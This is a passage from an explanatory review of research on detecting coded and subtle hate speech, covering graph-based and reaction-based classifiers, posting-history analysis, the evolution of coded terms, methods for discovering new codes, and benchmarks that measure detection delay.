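The researchers then looked at users on whom the two approaches disagreed, sampling at most 20 for each situation. When only AGNN recognised a hateful user, about 2% of the user's posts contained words from a list of hateful terms, compared with 5% for users the text model typically caught. On average, seven of the ten neighbours that most influenced AGNN's decision about these users were hateful, but when only the text model was right, six of the ten were not hateful. Das and colleagues conclude that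 the graph model can fail when a hateful user has mostly non-hateful neighbours, and that network information can't help identify someone who has few links to other hateful users.

One of their experiments comes close to simulating a careful user. They replaced the numerical summary of each hateful Gab user's posts in the test set with the average summary for non-hateful users, but left the connections alone. AGNN still recognised 51% of the hateful users it had recognised before the change. So if a user the model could detect began writing like non-hateful users but kept the same connections, the model would have about an even chance of still detecting them.

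That figure is probably too high for careful users elsewhere. The researchers left the neighbours' posts unchanged, and on Gab many of those were openly hateful. A shared code would disguise those posts too. The researchers also don't report how many harmless people in the same neighbourhoods the model would flag.

The reverse experiment had a more worrying result. When non-hateful users were given the average summary of hateful users' posts, AGNN correctly classified only 7% of those it had originally got right. Having harmless friends did almost nothing to prevent people from being misclassified when their posts looked hateful. The posts of someone who regularly quotes and rebuts hateful users could easily look that way.

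Graph models of this kind usually rely on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. According to *A (More) Realistic Evaluation Setup for Generalisation of Community Models* (2024), earlier research found that graph models can do worse than a model that ignores the network when connected accounts differ, though later papers dispute this. Bot detectors have the same problem, because bots can hide by interacting with real people. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) addresses this by encoding an account's own features separately from those of its neighbours, so that the neighbours' features don't obscure them. This would preserve the evidence in a hateful user's own posts, but a careful user's posts may contain very little that a model can recognise.

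Das and colleagues suggest linking isolated hateful users to others who attack the same group, whether or not they know one another. This is sensible for open hate, but the classifier often can't identify which group a coded post targets.

### Likes, dislikes and replies

Readers may understand a code that the classifier doesn't, and their reactions could reveal it. Gao, Jing and Lai tested this in *Improving Hate Speech Detection by Fusing Textual and User Interaction Representations* (2026), with data from a Chinese discussion site used mainly by students. They collected activity records for 132,755 users over the year to May 2025. Three annotators labelled each of 11,825 comments, and about a third were hateful.

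Their system, FUSH, first uses the language model RoBERTa to turn a comment's text into a list of numbers. A second model summarises each user from their record on the site, including the dislikes and reports they have received, and from the likes, dislikes and comments they have exchanged with others. It learns separately how much each kind of interaction matters. FUSH then combines the text with the summaries of the commenter and the person the comment answers to classify the comment as hateful or not. The researchers trained it on earlier comments and tested it on later ones, using only reactions from the training period.

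| Method | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, with worked examples | 81.24% | 87.76% |
| RoBERTa, text only | 89.05% | 92.33% |
| Qwen-3, text only | 89.37% | 92.30% |
| FUSH with likes | 90.33% | 93.04% |
| FUSH with comments | 91.66% | 93.94% |
| FUSH with dislikes | 91.77% | 94.19% |
| FUSH with all three | 92.94% | 95.04% |

FUSH beat the best text-only model by 3.57 F1 points. GPT-5.1 did much worse than the others, but it was given at most a few examples, while the other models were trained on thousands of comments from the same site.

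Dislikes were the most useful reaction, though only 0.11 points ahead of comments. But they are rare, so this signal is missing for most users. The site's records contained about 44,000 links between users based on dislikes, compared with 1.26 million based on likes, and 93% of users had never disliked anything.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a comment that mocked another user for fawning over a woman. RoBERTa classified it as harmless, but FUSH flagged it. The commenter had previously disliked the other user's posts three times, replied 17 times and liked only once, and the other user had attracted many dislikes and reports. This history is good evidence of a quarrel between two people, but much weaker evidence of whether someone is hostile to a minority. A careful user who hints at a minority to a friendly audience may get mostly likes, which were the least useful of the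 three signals.

People can also fake reactions. To simulate this, the researchers picked 10% of users at random and either doubled the strength of their links to others or added an equal number of false links. They had trained FUSH to resist such attacks by showing it altered versions of the network and rewarding it for giving each user nearly the same summary as in the original. With this training, the attack lowered F1 by 0.11 points, to 92.83%. Without it, F1 fell by 1.27 points, from 92.37% to 91.10%. But real attackers would not choose their victims at random. A group that mass-disliked one person might change the verdicts on that person's comments without noticeably affecting the overall F1.

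To test how FUSH handles users without a history, the researchers replaced the commenter in 20% of the test comments with a new account that had no record, while keeping the recipient's history. FUSH's F1 fell to 90.53%, still above the text-only models, but this figure also covers the 80% of comments whose commenters kept their histories. Accuracy over all the comments fell from 95.04% to 93.12%. If FUSH did as well as before on the unchanged comments, it classified only about 85% of the altered ones correctly, compared with 92% for the text-only models. On these numbers, a site would do better to judge new accounts by their text alone, including those of users who return under a new name after a suspension.

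FUSH classifies comments, not users. The earlier *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) similarly used information about an author's online community to improve the classification of 16,000 tweets. A platform could aggregate such scores by user, but it would then count the same background information once per comment. If a user's unpopularity adds 0.05 to the score of every comment they write, their average rises by 0.05 however harmless the comments are. In the previous section's separation formula, this could increase δ for some careful users, but it would also increase s, the lasting differences between ordinary users.

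### Names and account handles

The account name is a much simpler kind of user information. In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, Wiedemann and Wehrend used 15 versions of open language models to classify 803 Facebook and Telegram posts as antisemitic or not, once from the text alone and once with the author's name and handle added. They reasoned that a model with enough general knowledge would recognise, for example, that the weekly newspaper *Jüdische Allgemeine* often reports antisemitic incidents but is very unlikely to express antisemitism itself.

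F1 rose for eight of the models, stayed the same for two and fell for five. The table shows four of the stronger ones.

| Model | F1, text only | F1, with name | Precision, text only | Precision, with name | Recall, text only | Recall, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
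| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The researchers write that user information drastically reduces false positives, but precision rose only modestly. Qwen 3 improved because it found more antisemitic posts, and its precision didn't change. The benefit disappeared in the newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, which seem able to detect from the text whether a post is reporting or criticising antisemitism.

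Names probably help even less in detecting careful users. A model may recognize the name of a newspaper or a notorious extremist channel, but the handle of an unknown person who comments on local news provides almost no information. That person's posts from last month could be much more useful.

### Reading a whole history

A language model given all of a user's comments together could detect that they share a target, which scoring each comment separately does not show. In principle, this is the most direct remedy for sustained subtle abuse, and it works even if the user has no hateful friends and nobody reacts to the comments.

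Early attempts were crude. In 2021, an international competition called PAN asked researchers to identify people who spread hate on Twitter from 200 tweets per user. Many entrants to a similar PAN task on fake news had joined each user's tweets into one long text. *Unified and Multilingual Author Profiling for Detecting Haters* (2021), which describes an entry to the hate-speech competition, argues that this is a problem when only some of the tweets are hateful, and that a moderator needs a detailed justification to ban someone. The models of the time could also process only short texts. When Das and colleagues gave BERT, a widely used language model, all of a user's posts as a single document, it could process only the first 512 tokens, or roughly a page.

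The competition's labels would have been a poor test of whether a model could detect careful users anyway. According to *Fake News and Hate Speech* (2022), the organisers counted a user as a spreader if more than ten of the user's tweets were hateful. A user whose hostility emerged only from the tweets taken together would therefore have gone into the harmless group, and a model that recognised the pattern and flagged the user would have lost points.

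Current language models can read far longer texts, and there is some evidence that they use an author's history well. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) gave models a person's earlier messages in chronological order and asked for the person's stance or sentiment in a new one. One tweet about abortion seemed ambiguous or rhetorical by itself, but the author's history was full of pro-choice language, which made the stance clear. Another tweet criticised foreign aid, and without the history the model took its author for a conservative, although the earlier messages consistently linked family planning to women's health and opposed restrictions on it.

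These cases resemble the comment about the keys, but stance is easier to detect because people who hold a view on abortion usually state it openly somewhere in their history. A careful user may never openly state a hateful view. There seems to be no comparable test in which a language model reads whole posting histories to find people who spread hate while keeping every post below the threshold.

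A model would also need most of a careful user's history, along with the posts the user was answering. One version of the stance experiment limited the earlier messages to between 250 and 500 words, or about 10 to 20 tweets of 25 words each. If one in 20 of a careful user's tweets were coded, a random selection of 20 would contain none 36% of the time, and even a larger selection might contain too few to show a pattern.

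Reading that much about people intrudes on their privacy. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested whether GPT-4, now an old model, could infer an author's gender from 100 of their tweets, and concluded that language models were already very good at profiling authors. A system that reads histories to find hate could also infer the religion, ethnicity or sexuality of everyone whose posts it reads. This would sometimes help, because a model that correctly inferred that an author was gay would be less likely to mistake a reclaimed slur for abuse. But the platform would be guessing at the characteristics that hate-speech rules protect, for millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

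### Guilt by association

The obvious objection to most of this evidence is that using it means judging people by their associates. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* recommends its detector only as a first step, and raises the option of using the model only to detect possible hate while humans make every moderation decision. It adds that fairness and transparency are hard to achieve even for systems that look only at content.

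The choice of connections partly addresses this problem. The study used retweets, which usually express agreement. Users also choose what they retweet, but not who follows them. Retweets still have to be read, because some people repost hate to condemn it.

Das and colleagues hid names and follower lists from their annotators, so the labels reflect what users wrote rather than whom they knew. In that sense, the graph model uses connections only to predict what a reader of the posts would conclude. This is somewhat reassuring about the training data, but the model can still misjudge a harmless user.

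Gao and colleagues write that they use the records only to model how the community behaves, and they condemn using the technology for surveillance or for profiling beyond what safety requires. But their method can still classify the same sentence as hateful from one user and harmless from another because of how other people have treated those users. If users of a site dislike and report members of a minority out of prejudice, those members acquire records that resemble an abuser's. The protective training guards against fake reactions, but these prejudiced reactions would be sincere.

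A platform could avoid much of the unfairness by using connections and reactions only to decide whose posting history to read, and basing any penalty on posts it can show to the user. A journalist who follows extremists would lose some privacy but keep their account, and a suspended user could contest specific posts. Reviewers would still be unlikely to see a careful user who has ordinary friends, few reactions and no reports.

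## Whether detection keeps up with changing language

Once a platform knows a careful user's code, it can identify the user from posts that look harmless, but codes change. A group starts using an ordinary word in a hateful sense. Moderators, journalists or researchers notice, and the platform adds the word to a blocklist or retrains its classifier on examples. Some users then switch to another word, and the retrained classifier gives the new word the same low scores the first one used to get.

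A test set collected before users switch to a new code can't show that detection has fallen. Suppose a classifier finds 20% of the posts that use a certain code, and retraining raises this to 90%. Meanwhile, 70% of coded posts have come to use a replacement, and the classifier finds only 20% of those. It now finds 41% of all coded posts (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%), but it still finds 90% of those in the old test set.

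Even if a platform learns a code late, it can rescore old posts to help judge the users who wrote them. A careful user with 40 coded posts that each scored 0.1 might then have 40 above the post threshold. The platform would have to check when the word acquired its second meaning, though, because someone who wrote "Skype" in 2015 was not using the code that 4chan users launched in 2016.

### What users wrote after a message was masked

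The chat filter on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces blocked text with hash marks, so users can see at once what it blocks. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) collected about 2 million public chat messages, sent by 105,214 users in four popular games in 2024 and 2025. Roblox had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%.

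The researchers read 12,612 messages by 94 users, chosen from those with at least seven masked messages. These users reworded or respelled what Roblox had masked, or spread it over several messages. Some tried one version after another until the meaning came through. Because the sample included only users whose messages had often been masked, the study shows how users respond to a filter but not how common this behaviour is.

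Little of it concerned hate speech. Most of the published examples involve insults, sexual content or personal information, and all the code words the researchers saw after masking stood for swear words. A language model classed 7,254 conversations as unsafe and put 273 of them under hate speech. The researchers reviewed 40 of the 273 and confirmed 29. The model made many errors in both directions, so these counts are rough.

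People who are still learning what a filter accepts will have messages rejected repeatedly, so a simple count of rejections could identify them. On Roblox, a small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages. Kaushik and Hasan suggest reserving a slower, more capable model for people whom the filter has masked repeatedly. This wouldn't help with someone who learns a code that others have already worked out, because they may never have a message rejected.

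### How codes reach larger platforms

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organisation that studies extremism, has traced how antisemitic slang moves from 4chan to larger platforms. Its report *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) draws on about 305,000 posts collected from more than 15 platforms and forums between September 2025 and March 2026. ISD searched for roughly 1,000 keywords and kept the posts that a language model classified as antisemitic. The model had an F1 score of 0.87 on hand-labelled samples. About a quarter of the posts came from 4chan, but ISD kept only a fifth of what it collected there and estimates the true share at closer to 60%.

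Benzoni followed four expressions. One was openly abusive and hardly spread, with nearly three-quarters of its uses on 4chan. Two others were antisemitic but could pass for harmless slang. Both circulated on forums for years before their use rose sharply elsewhere, mainly on X, starting in October 2023 for one and in late 2025 for the other. The fourth was a word ending from misogynist forums that became everyday slang. Extremists then used it to build new antisemitic terms.

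A platform that had watched the forums might therefore have had years to learn two of these codes before they reached most of its users. Benzoni recommends treating a sudden rise in an old forum term as an early warning. But we can't tell from four chosen cases how long codes usually take to spread, and most new terms die out. The article's charts also begin years before its stated collection period, and it doesn't explain where the earlier data came from, so the dates are somewhat uncertain.

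Waiting until a coded term is common makes it harder to police. One such term came from a conspiracy theory about Jews and processed food, but many people now apply it to any junk food or bad television, with little idea of its origin. Suppose 90 of a term's 100 uses are hateful while it is confined to one forum, and 200 of its 1,000 uses are hateful after it spreads. Hateful uses have more than doubled, but the precision of a rule that flags every use has dropped from 90% to 20%.

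Benzoni also argues that classifiers based on embeddings will miss such terms because people use them alongside ordinary talk about food or entertainment, but the article doesn't test this claim. In experiments by Cheremetiev and colleagues, embedding models did well on some unfamiliar collections of implied hate, but the experiments did not test new codes separately.

People change coded language for fun as well as to evade detection. Brodersen and Fielitz's TikTok study, described by VOX-Pol, began with 20,965 posts published between January 2025 and February 2026. From autumn 2025, the most prominent hashtag referred to a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow Earth. People competed to invent increasingly absurd variations, and part of the fun was that outsiders wouldn't understand them. Jokes like these would probably keep changing even if TikTok removed nothing.

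In the hand-coded sample, the openly antisemitic posts had a median of about 1,800 views, and a quarter of them had more than about 16,500. A quarter of the ambiguous posts had more than 27,000. Ambiguity may help a post spread, but TikTok may also have removed some popular openly antisemitic posts before the researchers collected their data. The researchers chose their hashtags partly from earlier studies, so the sample may contain few undocumented codes.

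Users sometimes teach each other codes in public. In *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (VOX-Pol, 2025), Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe sorted comments under one TikTok video about Elon Musk's speech at President Trump's inauguration. The video had 131,000 comments, and some users explained to others how to use coded expressions correctly. Such explanations help a code spread, but moderators can also learn it from them.

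### Finding new codes

Researchers can look for codes by comparing how different communities use the same words. A program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. If researchers run the program separately on an extremist forum and on general social media, a brand name that appears among insults on the forum and among products elsewhere will stand out. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) describes several earlier studies that used this method to look for euphemisms. The method only produces candidates, because gamers and cooks also use ordinary words in their own ways.

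*IYKYK* (2025) tests whether language models can compile lists of extremist in-group language, which is taxing work for human moderators. It builds on a 2024 method by de Kock that compiles such lists from social and temporal patterns in online conversations.

Another approach starts from known codes and looks for expressions that appear in similar contexts. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) began with 659 posts containing known antisemitic expressions. A program picked out two- and three-word phrases that were both distinctive of individual posts and frequent overall. It then removed those that were already on its list or openly referred to Jews, which left 94 candidates.

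The researchers trained the language model BERT on another 56,000 posts and used it to compute a vector for each phrase in context. They compared each candidate's vector, a, with the vector of each of 14 known expressions, b, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program averaged the 14 results and checked whether the candidate phrase scored above the median of all candidates. It did this with ten different amounts of surrounding text and labelled a phrase antisemitic if it passed nine of the ten checks.

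Of the 94 candidates, 29 were antisemitic according to the researchers' reference labels. The program found 24 of them, missed five and wrongly flagged 14 others, for a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.83. That is accurate enough to give a human analyst a useful short list, but several choices limit what it can find:

- The program ignores single words, although many codes consist of one.
- About half the candidates pass each check by definition, because the threshold is the median. A collection with no new codes could still produce a list of suspects.
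- The reference labels came from glossaries and the first page of Google results, so a code that nobody had written about would count as a false alarm.

Some of the phrases it found were also new only to the program. Anti-hate organisations had already catalogued them.

*Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*, a second paper by the same team (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues), tested whether knowing coded terms improves a classifier. The team combined an ordinary BERT classifier with a version that read only the text around known coded terms. The combined classifier flagged a post if either version did. F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.96, and the combined classifier caught every antisemitic post in the test. But the test had only 132 posts, 95 of them antisemitic, so flagging every post would have given an F1 of 0.84.

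Sasse and colleagues set a harder test, called FETCH. A system receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. Their own system, EarShot, converts every post into a vector and, for each post that contains a known dog whistle, finds the most similar post. One version uses a language model to list the dog whistles in these similar posts. The other first discards posts that a classifier or a language model labels harmless, then extracts keywords from the rest. The table gives the best result for each version, judged by a measure that favours precision.

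| Collection | Posts | Precision, keyword version | Recall, keyword version | Precision, language-model version | Recall, language-model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 16,000 | 15% | 13% | 20% | 56% |
| Gab | About 300,000 | 15% | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Twitter | 7 million | 10% | 1% | 1% | 60% |

The Reddit task was the easiest because every post contained a dog whistle. On Twitter, a reviewer using the language-model version would have to read more than 100 suggestions for each correct one. Even in that collection, dog whistles were more common than on ordinary Twitter, since the researchers had made sure that at least one tweet in seven contained a dog whistle.

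The keyword version worked best when a conventional hate-speech classifier first discarded harmless posts, so coded posts that careful users already get past such classifiers may be discarded before the search begins. Sasse and colleagues also found that their systems tended to return older, better-known dog whistles and had trouble with recent ones.

The hidden dog whistles came from existing lists, which the language models could have seen in training, and that would inflate the results. Counting any suggestion outside the lists as wrong has the opposite effect, because some of those suggestions could be real codes that nobody had catalogued. The language models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and current models might do much better.

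The researchers who conducted the antisemitism studies have since built an app that follows the same principle. According to The Conversation, it looks for terms that are frequent in a post but rare on the platform, then checks how similar their context is to that of known antisemitic terms. The article gives no accuracy figures. It does report that new terms tend to come from a small number of influential people in antisemitic circles, which could narrow the search. Some terms spread widely, while others, such as one for a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 vaccines, soon disappear.

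### Fixed tests and later posts

HateCheck is a functional test, in which each group of test cases checks a particular ability, such as recognising a quotation that condemns hate. This helps researchers find where a model fails. But the current models Wang and Song tested already do very well on it overall, and a test published in 2021 can't contain codes invented since.

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that do well on fixed tests also do well as language changes. They ranked 20 models on HateCheck and three other fixed tests, then on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. The rank correlation between the HateCheck and Reddit results was −0.27 (90% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.13), where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

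A second experiment replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning. For six of the 20 models, this changed the classification in more than 10% of cases. Most of the coinages were not hateful codes, so this shows sensitivity to unfamiliar words in general. Performance on fixed tests also correlated only weakly with these results, and all eight confidence intervals in the study include zero. The results give no reason to assume that the best model on a fixed test will be the best on changing language, but they don't show that it will be worse.

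GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, but most of this decline may be due to hate becoming rarer in the sample rather than to new language. One small model recognised no hateful posts in any year, yet its F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which suggests that the hateful share fell from about half to about 30%. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.63 if its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels.

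The Persian tweets in *ParsHate* are better evidence that hate speech differs between periods. A model trained on another Persian dataset had a macro-F1 above 0.88 on tweets from 2020 to 2022, but only between the mid-0.50s and mid-0.60s on tweets from 2013 to 2015. Training on all the years together made the results more even. However, this test goes from newer language to older. Older examples can help a model with older language, but no existing dataset contains codes that people haven't invented yet.

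*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) provides a resource for testing detection across longer periods. It lists 19 English words that have kept an ordinary meaning while gaining a hateful or derogatory one, with 117 senses in all. The researchers started from more than 20,000 entries in existing lists and kept only words that appeared at least four times both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. This provides a long record of ordinary use but excludes recently coined words.

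### Training on harder examples

Another way to prepare for new evasions is to train a classifier on examples that fooled its predecessor. In DynaHate, people wrote posts meant to fool a model. The researchers trained the next model on these posts as well, and people then tried to fool that one. The process ran for four rounds.

The later models did no better on changing language. On the Reddit posts that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used, the first model had an average macro-F1 of 0.598 across the six years. The next three scored 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592. The first model was also the best of the four on sentences with recent coinages. People who try to fool a classifier may write differently from people who simply use the latest slang, so training on attempts to fool a classifier may not help it with new slang. This is one experiment with old models, and newer rounds with current models might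 work better.

Collecting such examples from people is slow, so some researchers have language models write the training data. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 457,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, more than half of them based on the likely writers of hateful 4chan posts. They selected 2,285 varied descriptions and had eight language models write texts about 34 identity groups from those points of view. After labelling, they had 791,000 texts and chose 67,000 of them for a balanced training set.

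Training on this set raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 0.71 to 0.78 on four existing benchmarks. A model from the DynaHate project gained less, rising from 0.75 to 0.78. DeBERTa-v3, which is much smaller than Llama, also reached 0.78 and beat OpenAI's moderation service on two of the four benchmarks. Models this small take little compute to run on every post.

These are useful gains across datasets and target groups, but they don't show that the models can handle new codes, because the benchmarks are fixed and the 4chan posts date from 2016 to 2019. Zhang and colleagues also used only 4chan posts that Perspective API had scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity. This excluded any writer whose posts all scored lower, so the hateful descriptions come from people an existing classifier could detect. The other descriptions come from a general collection and may lead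 to subtler texts, but they have no established link to how careful users write.

Tests are much harder for models when harmful texts are revised in response to the moderator's decisions than when the texts are fixed. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven leading models on texts revised this way, and they missed an average of 80% of them. The benchmark is based on content from Chinese platforms, most of which is not hate speech.

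### Measuring the delay

Detection is catching up if the time between a code's first hateful use and its detection is getting shorter. ISD's charts show when codes spread, but not when any platform's classifier began to catch them. Measuring the delay would require posts newer than the classifier's training data, and people who look for new codes without relying on the classifier, since the codes it misses would otherwise go uncounted.

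For each new code, these people would search archives for the earliest hateful use they could find. They would then test each version of the classifier on fresh samples of hateful and ordinary uses. A code might count as detected once the classifier finds 80% of the hateful uses and flags no more than 5% of the ordinary ones. Without the limit on ordinary uses, a platform could appear to succeed by blocking every use of a common word.

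The result must include codes the classifier never detects. In this invented example, five new codes appear each year, and the researchers follow each one for 12 months.

| | Months to detection | Average for detected codes | Median for all five codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Second year | 2, 4, and three codes not detected | 3 | More than 12 |

The average for detected codes suggests that detection has become twice as fast, although the classifier now misses most of the codes.

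Faster detection may also fail to reduce hate if users replace codes even faster. If people use a code at a steady rate, the share of its uses that occur before detection is the delay divided by the code's lifetime. With a six-month delay, half the uses of a code that lasts a year occur before detection. If the delay falls to three months but codes last only four months, the share rises to three-quarters.

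Use of a coded expression is rarely steady over time. Two of the expressions that Benzoni followed circulated on forums for years before they became widely used, so a platform could have detected them late and still caught most of their uses. A one-month delay might be too long for a joke that spreads and fades within a few weeks. The researchers should therefore also count how many hateful uses came before detection and how many people saw them. To measure the effect on careful users, they would record how many of each code's users the platform eventually identified, and how long after their first coded post it identified them.
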